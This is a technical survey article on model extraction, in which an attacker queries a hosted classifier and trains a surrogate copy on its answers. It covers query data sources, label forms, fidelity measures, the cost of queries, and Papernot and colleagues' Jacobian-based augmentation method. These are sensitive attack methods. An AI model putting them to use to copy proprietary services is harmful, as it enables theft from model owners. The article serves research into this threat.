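# Choice of query data for training stolen surrogate models

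## How a surrogate is trained and what data an attacker may hold

In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker sends inputs to a machine-learning model that its owner keeps on a server, then trains a second model on the answers. The attacker needs no more access than an ordinary customer has. A customer of a commercial image classifier, for example, uploads a photograph through a programming interface and receives a label, but never sees the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its training data. The model under attack is the victim, the copy is the surrogate, and a query is one input sent to the victim together with the answer it returns. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) traces the attack to Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who had the victim label the attacker's dataset and then trained a model to match the labels.

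### The procedure

The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker gathers unlabelled inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, where $m$ is no larger than the query budget, the most queries the attacker can make.
2. The attacker sends each input to the victim $V$ and records the answer $V(x_i)$.
3. The attacker stores the pairs $(x_i, V(x_i))$ as a transfer set.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate $S$ on the transfer set, treating the victim's answers as if they were ordinary labels.

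In the last step the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights, a small batch of examples at a time, to reduce a loss that measures how far its outputs lie from the victim's. For a task with $K$ classes the usual choice is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V(x_i)_k \,\log S(x_i)_k$$

Here $V(x_i)_k$ is the probability that the victim assigns to class $k$. The loss is small when the surrogate gives high probability to the classes that the victim did. The formula does not use the true class, so the attacker does not need to know it.

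The term "transfer set" comes from distillation, a technique for compressing a large model into a small one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) introduced the technique under the name "distillation". Step 1 is the hard one for an attacker, who usually lacks the training data that an owner distilling a model usually has.

Attackers who hold plenty of real inputs can query the target and train the surrogate just once, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this as the standard setting. Attackers with few inputs work in rounds. *PRADA* (2018) describes a general process in which the attacker queries the target with a handful of "seed samples", trains a first surrogate, uses it to synthesise more inputs, then queries the target with those and trains again. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) uses the same loop and stops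 when the budget runs out.

### Hard and soft labels

How much the attacker learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. A hard label gives only the most likely class, such as "cat". A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog, and 0.05 spread over the other classes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists four forms that reveal more than a hard label: the top label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

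The small probabilities in a soft label, which a hard label omits, carry information. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, attacked a ten-class classifier of clothing images by querying it only with images of shirts and bags. The victim returned soft labels, and the surrogate still recognised 68.7% of test images from the other eight classes. When the researchers instead removed every image to which the victim gave more than 10% confidence in any of those eight classes, the figure fell to 16.9%.

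*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) surveys 44 attack papers and reports that every paper that compared probabilities with hard labels obtained better surrogates from probabilities. Many commercial interfaces return only the top class, so *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) uses hard labels in its experiments.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Two measures describe how good a surrogate is. Here $s(x)$ and $v(x)$ are the top classes that the surrogate and victim assign to an input $x$, and the test set has $N$ inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

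$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=y_i] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=v(x_i)]$$

Accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth, fidelity with the victim, mistakes included. Suppose a test set has ten images:

| Image | True class | Victim | Surrogate | Surrogate correct? | Same as victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | various | all correct | all correct | yes (7) | yes (7) |
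| 8 | deer | deer | horse | no | no |
| 9 | truck | car | truck | yes | no |
| 10 | cat | dog | cat | yes | no |

The victim labels eight of the ten images correctly. The surrogate labels nine correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, but it agrees with the victim on only seven, so its fidelity is 70%. A surrogate that reproduced the victim's label on every image would have 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy.

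The same thing happens in practice. Raj and Varma attacked a classifier that was 80.74% accurate, using 5,000 queries and a much larger model as the surrogate. The surrogate reached 82.97% accuracy, higher than the original, but the two models agreed on only 73.20% of test images. Given only those two accuracies, agreement could have been anywhere from about 64% to about 98%, so readers can learn little about fidelity from a paper that reports only accuracy.

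The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service needs accuracy and does not need to reproduce the victim's errors. An attacker preparing a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the victim, needs fidelity.

Very high fidelity is also harder to reach. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates for a clothing classifier under ideal conditions for the attacker, and agreement on test images stayed near 93%. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of training batches, agreement reached only 93.7%, because small random differences in the hardware's arithmetic remained. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates match the victim far better on images the victim classifies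 correctly than on those it gets wrong, so a more accurate victim can be copied more faithfully.

### Training on one distribution, judged on another

The inputs an attacker can get are rarely the inputs on which the copy has to work. Let $P$ be the task distribution, the kind of input the victim was built for, and $Q$ the query distribution, from which the attacker draws. Training solves

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\,d(V(x), S(x))\,\big],$$

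where $d$ is a measure of disagreement such as the cross-entropy above. The attacker, however, cares about

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[\,s(x)=y\,] \quad\text{or}\quad \Pr_{x\sim P}[\,s(x)=v(x)\,],$$

which are accuracy and fidelity on the task. Nothing in the first expression guarantees a good value for the others unless $Q$ resembles $P$. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, add that when the two distributions are close and the budget is large enough, theft is generally inevitable, since the victim has to answer honest users correctly on exactly those inputs.

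In a geometric example from Shafran and colleagues, a classifier divides the plane along a straight line through the origin, and the task concerns only points whose horizontal coordinate is between 20 and 80. If the line continues unchanged outside that range, queries there are as useful as queries inside it, and two points on the boundary determine the slope. If the line instead bends once on each side of the range, an attacker who does not know where the range begins and ends has to estimate five parameters and needs at least six points. Further bends raise this to nine parameters and ten points, even though the boundary inside the range is unchanged.

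Measurements on real images are consistent with this. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, copied a victim that was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Queries from CIFAR-100, whose pictures come from the same parent collection, gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The loss of accuracy from unrelated queries also depends on the task. When the victim was a model that reads house numbers, completely random inputs gave a surrogate with over 84% accuracy.

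### The kinds of data

CIFAR-10 is the usual test case. It contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

Original data are samples from the victim's training set or from the same distribution. For a victim trained on CIFAR-10, these are CIFAR-10 images with the labels removed, which Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker.

In-domain data are real samples of the same kind as the target model's training data, but collected from another source. Oliynyk and colleagues used CINIC-10, a separate dataset with the same ten classes.

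Unrelated data are real samples chosen without regard to the victim's task. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) used 100,000 photographs as queries, taking 100 from each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a general collection of 1.2 million images.

Generated data come from a program or a generative model, so the attacker sends no real samples to the victim. For example, the attacker might send pictures of things like cats and trucks made by an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which *Attackers Can Do Better* also tested.

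A seed set is a small number of real samples from which the attacker synthesises further inputs. For example, a program might alter 100 CIFAR-10 photographs to produce thousands of variants. The seeds may be original or in-domain, so the term describes how much real data the attacker starts with rather than where it came from.

The literature uses other names for all of these:

| Kind of data | Common names | In or out of distribution |
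|---|---|---|
| Original | original data | in |
| In-domain | problem-domain (PD) data | out |
| Unrelated | non-problem-domain (NPD) data, proxy data | out |
| Generated | artificial or synthetic data; the attack is "data-free" | out |
| Seed set | seed samples, partial data | usually in |

Shafran and colleagues say they follow the field in using the labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" loosely, with "out" covering everything that does not come from the distribution of the victim's training data. The label "out-of-distribution" can therefore apply to both a CINIC-10 photograph of a cat and an ImageNet photograph of a teapot, though the cat is likely to be a much better query. The phrase "surrogate dataset" can also be misread, since in several papers it means the attacker's stand-in data, not data produced by the surrogate model.

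### Why so few attacks can be compared

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, by Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), is the broadest attempt to organize this literature. It reviews 47 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by the attacker's data into four groups: original, problem-domain, non-problem-domain and data-free. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues mostly had to infer the group from the experiments, because only a small fraction of the papers stated what the attacker was assumed to know, and some of those tested a different assumption.

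According to the review, two results are comparable only if the attackers start with the same knowledge. The review combines the four kinds of data with three kinds of answer (labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients) and with whether the surrogate shares the victim's architecture, which gives 24 cases. A quarter of these cases have no papers. The case with the most papers, which combines unrelated data, hard labels and a different architecture, has at most 11.

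On CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues reached 0.92 of their victim's accuracy with 20 million queries and no real images. The simplest attack that Jagielski and colleagues ran reached about 0.90 with 4,000 queries, all images from the victim's own training set. The scores are close, but they are weak evidence of which method is better, because one attacker had the right data and the other had a query budget 5,000 times as large. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit model explanations, gives a similar list of conditions that have to match, and adds the attacker's goal and the query budget.

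Research also covers the types of query data unevenly. Of the 44 papers that *Attackers Can Do Better* tabulates, 49% use unrelated data, 33% original, 27% generated and only 18% in-domain (some use more than one type). Oliynyk and colleagues consider in-domain attacks potentially the most threatening because photographs of most everyday things are easy to collect.

The boundaries between the groups are uncertain, and the review discusses three borderline cases. In one, the victim is trained on half of a dataset and the attacker holds the other half. Some authors use "original" only for the exact training images and would call the attacker's half problem-domain data. The reviewers call it original because both halves come from the same distribution.

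Researchers also disagree about how to handle accidental overlap, since an attacker who sends general photographs may unintentionally include pictures of the victim's classes. Atli and colleagues counted shared labels and found that 42% of the classes in Caltech, a dataset of everyday objects, also occur in ImageNet, compared with 1% for a dataset of bird species. Some authors delete the shared classes and others only report them. The reviewers leave such attacks in the unrelated group because more than half of the samples were unrelated in every case. Counting label names can miss overlap. Atli and colleagues report none between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class and ImageNet has classes for many dog breeds.

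The last dispute is whether an attack counts as data-free if the attacker never sends real images to the victim but uses them to train the generator that makes the queries. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) separately reports a "completely data-free" variant, which uses synthetic images instead. Oliynyk and colleagues count an attack as data-free whenever the surrogate learns from no real samples, but they concede that an attacker who needs unrelated photographs to train the generator must have the same data as one who sends them to the victim.

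### Pretrained starting weights

An attacker seldom has to train a surrogate from scratch, because public libraries offer image models already trained on ImageNet. Starting from one gives the surrogate general visual features, often the same ones the victim's owner started from. Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 Caltech images to a victim with 78.4% accuracy. The surrogate reached 78.1% when it started from ImageNet weights and 20.1% when the same architecture started from random weights. An attacker who sends only generated pictures but starts from ImageNet weights therefore still relies on more than a million real photographs. The surrogate's starting weights are unreported for 29 of the 47 attacks in the 2025 review.

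## Holding part of the victim's training data

An attacker may hold part of a victim's training set because the owner used a public dataset, or because the attacker once supplied the owner with images. Shafran and colleagues measured how much this helps and concluded that access to data from the victim's distribution matters more than other factors, including how the attacker picks queries. If they are right, many attacks save the attacker less than their inventors suppose, because the attacker has to find the right data before the victim's answers become useful.

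### Counting points on a boundary

The argument starts from their geometric example, in which the attacker needs 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on how often the boundary bends outside the middle stretch that the task covers. Those numbers follow from a simple count. A boundary made of $k$ straight pieces has $k$ slopes, one of which applies to the piece through the origin, and $k-1$ places where it bends, so the attacker has

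$$k + (k-1) = 2k-1$$

unknown numbers to estimate. The minimum number of points is one more than that, $2k$, and the three cases have one, three and five pieces.

An attacker who already holds inputs from the middle stretch can ignore the bends and needs only two points in all three cases. Knowing where the task lies saves no points when the line is straight, four when it has two bends, and eight when it has four. An attacker without that knowledge also cannot tell which case applies before querying the victim.

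The example makes the attack look easier than it would be, because it counts points that lie exactly on the boundary. A real victim returns a class, so the attacker would have to search for a boundary point between two inputs with different labels, halving the gap with each query. Ten queries would locate one such point to about a thousandth of the original distance. An image classifier also takes thousands of numbers per input rather than two, so the example explains why task inputs help but does not show how much.

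### What a random share buys

Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random share of the victim's training set, had the victim label it, and trained a surrogate on the labeled data. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Task | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, 10% held | Surrogate, 50% held |
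|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 79.21% | 92.09% |
| MNLI | 83.64% | 77.85% | 81.94% |

The surrogate trained on 5,000 images, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, misclassified 20.79% of test images, more than four times the victim's 4.46%. With 25,000 images, half of the training set, its error rate fell to 7.91%, which is still nearly twice the victim's but low enough to make it a usable copy of the image classifier.

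With 10% of the victim's training data, the language model's surrogate was 5.79 points behind the victim, compared with 16.33 points for CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so a tenth of it is nearly eight times as many examples as a tenth of CIFAR-10. Guessing also scores about 33% on MNLI, which has three possible answers, and 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten, so a poor surrogate can't fall as far behind the victim on MNLI. For both reasons, the percentage of the training set held is a poor basis for comparing tasks.

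They are also an imperfect guide within a task. The simplest attack by Jagielski and colleagues reached about 0.90 of its victim's accuracy with 4,000 original CIFAR-10 images, whereas Shafran and colleagues reached 0.83 with 5,000. The two studies used different models and training procedures, which can evidently matter as much as another thousand images.

A random share also favours the attacker because it contains every class in roughly the right proportion, which a leaked folder or one supplier's contribution might not. An attacker with 5,000 images of ships and trucks would hold the same percentage of the training set but know much less about how the victim separates cats from dogs.

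### Filling up the rest of the budget

Most attackers with 500 good images would send more than 500 queries. In the next experiment, Shafran and colleagues let the attacker send its share of the victim's training data and then use the rest of the query budget for images from other datasets, random noise, or generated images.

These extra queries helped more when the attacker had less of the original data. With 1% of the training set (about 50 images per class for CIFAR-10), they raised accuracy a great deal. With 50%, they added at most 1.4 points. Even a 1.4-point gain would close less than half of the 3.45-point gap that remained on CIFAR-10.

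This pattern makes sense if both kinds of query teach the surrogate some of the same things. 500 photographs are too few for a network to learn general features such as edges, textures and outlines, and the victim's answers to almost any varied set of pictures can help it learn them. A surrogate trained on 25,000 task images already has those features but still needs to learn how the victim handles difficult task images, which noise or pictures of other things rarely reveal.

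The result supports the claim that original data dominates, but only for attackers who have plenty of it. For an attacker with 1%, much of the surrogate's performance comes from the other queries. An attacker can also get a good copy without any original data. Truong and colleagues reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10 with queries from CIFAR-100 alone, slightly more than Shafran and colleagues got from half of the real training set. The two experiments used different training set-ups, so the 1.4-point difference means little. How closely the queries resemble the task's data seems to matter more than whether they come from the training set.

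### A victim that misleads outside its task

Extra queries help only if the victim's behaviour on inputs from outside the task is related to its behaviour on task inputs. In the geometric example, this holds if the line continues straight but not if it bends. Shafran and colleagues tested this on real classifiers by altering the victim so that it treats task inputs as before but gives misleading, consistent answers to inputs from outside the task.

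The deception works because the victim answers unrelated inputs consistently. If it answered them at random, an attacker could send the same picture twice, see two different labels and discard the pair. Consistent answers look like the output of an ordinary classifier. A surrogate can learn to reproduce them all and still learn nothing that helps it on the task, just as an attacker can map the bends in the line perfectly without finding the slope in the middle.

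The original victim and the altered one are equally accurate for honest customers, yet unrelated queries are much less useful against the altered one. The benefit of such queries therefore comes from the way ordinary networks tend to apply features learned for the task to other images, which a good classifier does not have to do. An attacker who holds task inputs does not depend on this tendency, because the owner cannot give misleading answers on those inputs without also misleading customers.

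It is less certain that real services could behave like the altered victim. The owner would need a reliable way to tell task inputs from others, and a customer who uploaded an unusual but legitimate photograph would sometimes get a wrong answer. An attacker might also notice that the service kept labelling clear photographs of cats as ships. The altered victim is best read as showing that attacks with unrelated data are not guaranteed to succeed, since most published attacks target victims that are not designed to mislead.

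### The victim as a labelling oracle

So far the attacker has used both the held images and the victim's answers. To separate their effects, Shafran and colleagues compared surrogates trained on the victim's soft labels, its hard labels, and the dataset's true labels. An attacker who trains on the true labels never queries the victim and is training a model in the ordinary way.

The comparison led Shafran and colleagues to call the victim a "labeling oracle", meaning a source of labels for images that the attacker has to supply. On this view, the attack saves the cost of paying people to label the images, but not the cost of finding the images. By their account, the literature commonly claims or presumes that it saves both.

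If the attacker queries the victim with images from its training set, the hard label (the top class) is nearly always the true label, because the victim was trained on those labels and modern networks usually fit their training images almost perfectly. A surrogate trained on the victim's hard labels can therefore hardly differ from one trained on the true labels. On fresh images from the same distribution, the victim would be wrong about 4.46% of the time, so the two sets of labels would differ more.

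Soft labels are the exception, since an ordinary dataset does not contain them.

### The break-even price of a query

If an attack saves only the labelling bill, it pays only while the queries cost less than that bill. With a bill of $C$ dollars and $n$ queries, the highest price per query at which the attacker breaks even is

$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{n}.$$

Shafran and colleagues used a cost of $2,400 for labelling CIFAR-10. An attacker who spends no more than that can pay up to $0.80 per query when sending 3,000 real images ($2,400 / 3,000), but only $0.00012 per query when sending the 20 million generated images that data-free attacks may require ($2,400 / 20,000,000).

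Current prices fall between the two. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, detecting labels with Amazon's image-analysis service costs $0.0010 per image for the first million images in a month, $0.0008 for the next four million and $0.0006 for the next thirty million.

| Attack | Queries | Break-even price per query | Cost at Amazon's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 3,000 | $0.80 | $3 |
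| Generated images | 20 million | $0.00012 | $13,200 |

$2,400 buys 2.75 million queries in one month at these rates, so an attack that needs more loses money by this test. The small attack might cost nothing, because new customers can receive up to $200 in credits.

With real images, however, the comparison overstates the attacker's savings. Labelling the whole dataset of 60,000 images costs $2,400, or about $0.04 per image, but the 3,000 queries cover only a twentieth of it. (Only 50,000 of those images are for training, so 5% of the training set would be 2,500 images and the break-even price would be $0.96 per query.) A surrogate trained on 3,000 images is worse than one trained on the whole dataset, and the attacker could have paid people about $120 to label the same 3,000 images. When both methods label the same images, the break-even price is $0.04 per query, and the attack saves $117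 rather than nearly $2,400.

The comparison is also unfair to the attacker with generated images, who has no photographs and would have to collect them before spending the $2,400 on labelling. The $13,200 looks like a bad bargain for everyday objects, whose photographs are cheap to collect, but it might be the cheapest way to get a model when outsiders cannot obtain the images, as with scans held by a hospital.

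### How good are the labels an attacker could buy?

The labelling-oracle argument assumes that an attacker would otherwise buy true labels. People paid a few cents to label images make mistakes, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They posted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task contained ten images and paid a base reward of $0.03, and three workers did each task independently.

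At that rate one label costs $0.003 and three labels for every image cost $450, before bonuses and Amazon's commission. Between 17% and 18% of single labels were wrong. When Wei and colleagues took the majority answer of the three workers, 9.03% were still wrong, about twice the error rate of the victim that Shafran and colleagues used. The workers tended to make the same mistakes, and extra votes cannot correct an error that most voters share. For example, they confused trucks and cars with each other in roughly 25% to 30% of cases. Some of the errors arose because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels and hard to make out.

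Other published rates are higher. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, part of the documentation for Amazon's machine-learning platform, sets out what customers can pay a Mechanical Turk worker for one image-classification task, starting at $0.012. The cost of labelling 3,000 images would then be:

| Source of labels | Cost of 3,000 images |
|---|---|
| Victim, at Amazon's query price | $3 |
| One worker per image, at the base pay in Wei and colleagues | $9 |
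| Three workers per image, same pay | $27 |
| One worker per image, at AWS's lowest rate | $36 |
| Three workers per image, same rate | $108 |

The victim is the cheapest of these and probably the most accurate, but it saves at most about $100, and few thieves would risk a lawsuit for that. Shafran and colleagues are therefore right that an attacker who has the images gains little on everyday photographs, but this is because labels are cheap to buy, rather than because purchased labels are as good as the victim's.

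Soft labels change the cost comparison somewhat. People can also produce them, if enough people label the same image and the buyer counts the votes. Wei and colleagues mention an earlier project that collected about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Even at $0.003 a label, that many labels would cost roughly $0.15 an image, or about $460 for 3,000 images. A victim that returns probabilities supplies something similar for $3.

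The saving becomes large when only specialists can label the data. Suppose a radiologist charges $5 to read a chest X-ray. Labels for 3,000 X-rays would cost $15,000, and more if a second doctor had to check them. If a diagnostic service charged ten cents a query, the same labels would cost $300. A clinic with thousands of unlabelled scans and no budget for radiologists fits the labelling-oracle description exactly and would benefit greatly from such a service. The experiments provide little evidence about this case because ordinary people can label both CIFAR-10 and MNLI.

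The victim's answers can also carry more information than human labels on the attacker's images. Its owner may have trained it on far more data than the attacker will ever see. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the victim had learned from a billion Instagram images. Such a victim's answers on the attacker's few thousand pictures reflect some of what it learned from that larger dataset, which true labels for the same pictures would not, so it is more than a substitute for human labellers. In the tests where the attacker held a share of the training set, by contrast, the victim's only advantage was the part of one modest dataset that the attacker lacked.

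An attacker who wants fidelity can't substitute true labels for the victim's outputs, because true labels train the surrogate to give the right answer where the victim is wrong.

### Copies that agree equally well and still differ

Even when the attacker has suitable data, high fidelity leaves much about the surrogate undetermined. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examines this for attackers who hold data from the victim's distribution. The researchers split each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing. They also gave the surrogate the victim's architecture, which is another advantage for the attacker.

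After stealing a model, they made many slight variants of it using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of a network's units. They used ten fractions from 1% to 10%, and for the census tasks and medical images they sampled 5,000 variants at each. The variants represent the many surrogates that would fit the victim's answers about equally well, which researchers call a Rashomon set.

Two numbers describe how much the variants differ. Let $h_0$ be the stolen surrogate, $h$ a variant from the set $R$, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the test inputs:

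$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{h\in R}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in R}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the surrogate. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with it. For example, if there are four inputs and three variants, and each variant disagrees with the surrogate on just one input, a different one for each variant, discrepancy is 25% and ambiguity is 75%.

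Three of the tasks used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, or still lives in the same home as a year earlier. With dropout of at most 3%, the results were:

| Task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | 28–65% | about 4–5% |
| Same home | 40–100% | close to 0% |

Fidelity stayed above 91% on all three tasks with Knockoff Nets, an attack that adapts its choice of queries. With a simpler attack that queries an auxiliary dataset and trains on the returned probabilities, fidelity stayed above 94% on the employment and same home tasks and mostly above 85% on the income task.

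The same thing happened with other kinds of data. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, fidelity stayed near 96% at every dropout rate while ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70%. For a language model that classifies the sentiment of financial news, fidelity stayed at 92% or higher, and ambiguity was already 32% at a dropout rate of 3%.

Ambiguity can be high even when each variant almost always agrees with the surrogate, because a person counts as affected if any one of the 5,000 variants gives them a different answer. If each variant changed the answer for a random 0.1% of people, about 99% of people would be affected by at least one. Something like this probably happened on the same-home task, where ambiguity reached 100% and discrepancy was close to zero. Discrepancy is the better guide for an attacker who will use only one copy. It is large enough to matter on the income task, where two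 copies of similar quality can disagree on one person in ten.

It also matters which people the copy and the victim disagree on. The researchers compared white and Black people in the census data, using measures such as statistical parity, the gap between two groups in the share who receive a positive prediction. The fairness measures varied noticeably among the variants for income and employment, especially after the simpler attack, but stayed close together for the same-home task. Copies with the same fidelity can differ in how they treat a minority. Suppose a copy has 95% fidelity, disagreeing with the victim on 50 of 1,000 people, and 100 of the 1,000 belong to a minority. If the disagreements are spread evenly, five people in the minority get a different answer, compared with 50 if the disagreements all fall on the minority.

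A lender who stole a credit model because it had passed a fairness audit could not assume that the copy would pass too, though this may not matter to a thief who sells predictions in bulk.

The study does not establish how much of this variation comes from stealing. The researchers trained one victim and made one copy per dataset and attack, and they report no matching set of dropout variants for the victim. A network trained on the same records without stealing might vary just as much. The researchers also expect larger differences when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, but they did not test this.

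## Expanding a small seed set with synthetic inputs

An attacker who can't get 5,000 images from the victim's distribution may still get 100. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) turned seed sets of about that size into thousands of queries by altering each image slightly and having the victim label the copies. Their method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, uses the surrogate to decide how to alter each image.

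Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate to craft adversarial examples rather than to steal a service. Adversarial examples are inputs with changes so small that a person still sees, say, a stop sign, while the victim model classifies it as a yield sign. Computing such changes normally requires the model's weights. The attacker has only the surrogate's weights, but changes that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. The method therefore aims to copy the boundaries between the victim's classes with few queries, and Papernot and colleagues state that they did not design it to maximise accuracy.

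They also tried querying the victim with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from it.

### How the method alters an image

The attack follows the usual loop for attackers with few inputs, who query the target model, train a surrogate on its labels, synthesise new inputs and repeat. It starts from a few seeds, such as ten images of each digit, and needs only hard labels.

The attacker synthesises new inputs by altering those already collected. For each input, the attacker works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the surrogate's probability for the label the victim assigned, then shifts that pixel up or down accordingly by a small fixed amount, $\lambda$. The attacker adds the shifted copies to the set and queries the victim with them next.

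The direction of each shift comes from the Jacobian, a table showing how fast each output of the surrogate changes with each input number. If $p_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in image $x$, the entry for class $k$ is

$$J_{k,i}(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)_k}{\partial p_i}.$$

For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, the table has 10 rows and 784 columns. The attacker needs only the row for $v(x)$, the class that the victim assigned. If $X_\rho$ is the set of inputs after $\rho$ rounds and $X_0$ is the seed set, the update is

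$$X_{\rho+1} = X_\rho \,\cup\, \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(J_{v(x)}(x)\big) : x \in X_\rho\,\},$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ replaces each positive number with 1 and each negative number with −1. Papernot and colleagues mostly used $\lambda = 0.1$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, and the victim calls it a cat. The surrogate's probability for "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-(2p_1-p_2)})$, which is 65% here. Raising the first pixel raises this probability and raising the second lowers it, so the attacker changes the image to (0.6, 0.3), and the probability becomes 71%. If the victim calls the new image a dog, the attacker has found an input that the surrogate confidently gets wrong.

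The later papers *PRADA* and *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* describe a step in the opposite direction, using the gradient of the surrogate's loss, which rises as the probability of the victim's label falls. In the example, this step leads to (0.4, 0.5), where the probability of "cat" is 57%. The image moves towards the boundary with the other class, where a query can locate the victim's own boundary more precisely.

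Papernot and colleagues also found it useful to reverse direction every few rounds by multiplying $\lambda$ by −1, because after several rounds many pixels reach black or white and cannot move further.

### Counting the queries

Each round creates one new input for every input already in the set, so $n$ seeds become $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ inputs after $\rho$ rounds. The attacker keeps the old labels and queries only the new inputs, so the total number of queries equals the size of the set.

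| Rounds | 100 seeds | 150 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 153,600 |

The last round always accounts for half of the bill. After six rounds, only one input in 64 is a real image.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list. The attacker lets the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds, then alters only $\kappa$ randomly chosen inputs in each later round. The total becomes

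$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho-\sigma).$$

An attacker who starts with 100 seeds, runs three ordinary rounds, and then adds 400 new inputs in each of the next seven makes 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries, instead of the 102,400 that ten ordinary rounds would require.

To draw the sample, the attacker starts with the first $\kappa$ inputs on the list. Each later input, the $i$-th on the list, then replaces a randomly chosen member of the sample with probability $\kappa/i$. This gives every input the same chance of ending up in the sample. With a sample of two and a list of three, for example, the third input is included with probability 2/3, and each of the first two remains with probability $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Since the attacker already has the whole list, any other uniform random draw would work as well.

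The next table gives the fidelity of neural-network surrogates in the last of ten rounds, starting from 100 MNIST test images. The victims include a neural network and four older kinds of classifier.

| Victim | Basic method | With alternating steps | With alternating steps and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
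| Nearest neighbour | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |

Papernot and colleagues say that surrogates trained with both refinements still beat the basic method, but this is true for only three of the five victims. The refined surrogates do not beat it for the support vector machine, and they trail it by 14 points for the decision tree. Even so, a 28-fold cut in queries is worth a small loss of fidelity.

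### Test images compared with handmade digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a model they could not inspect. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for customers. The resulting classifier had 94.97% accuracy and returned only hard labels.

The researchers attacked the victim model using two seed sets. One contained 150 MNIST test images, which were not in the victim's training data. For the other, they wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each, and converted them to the MNIST format. The query totals below follow from the doubling rule.

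| Round | Queries, MNIST seeds | Accuracy | Queries, handmade seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

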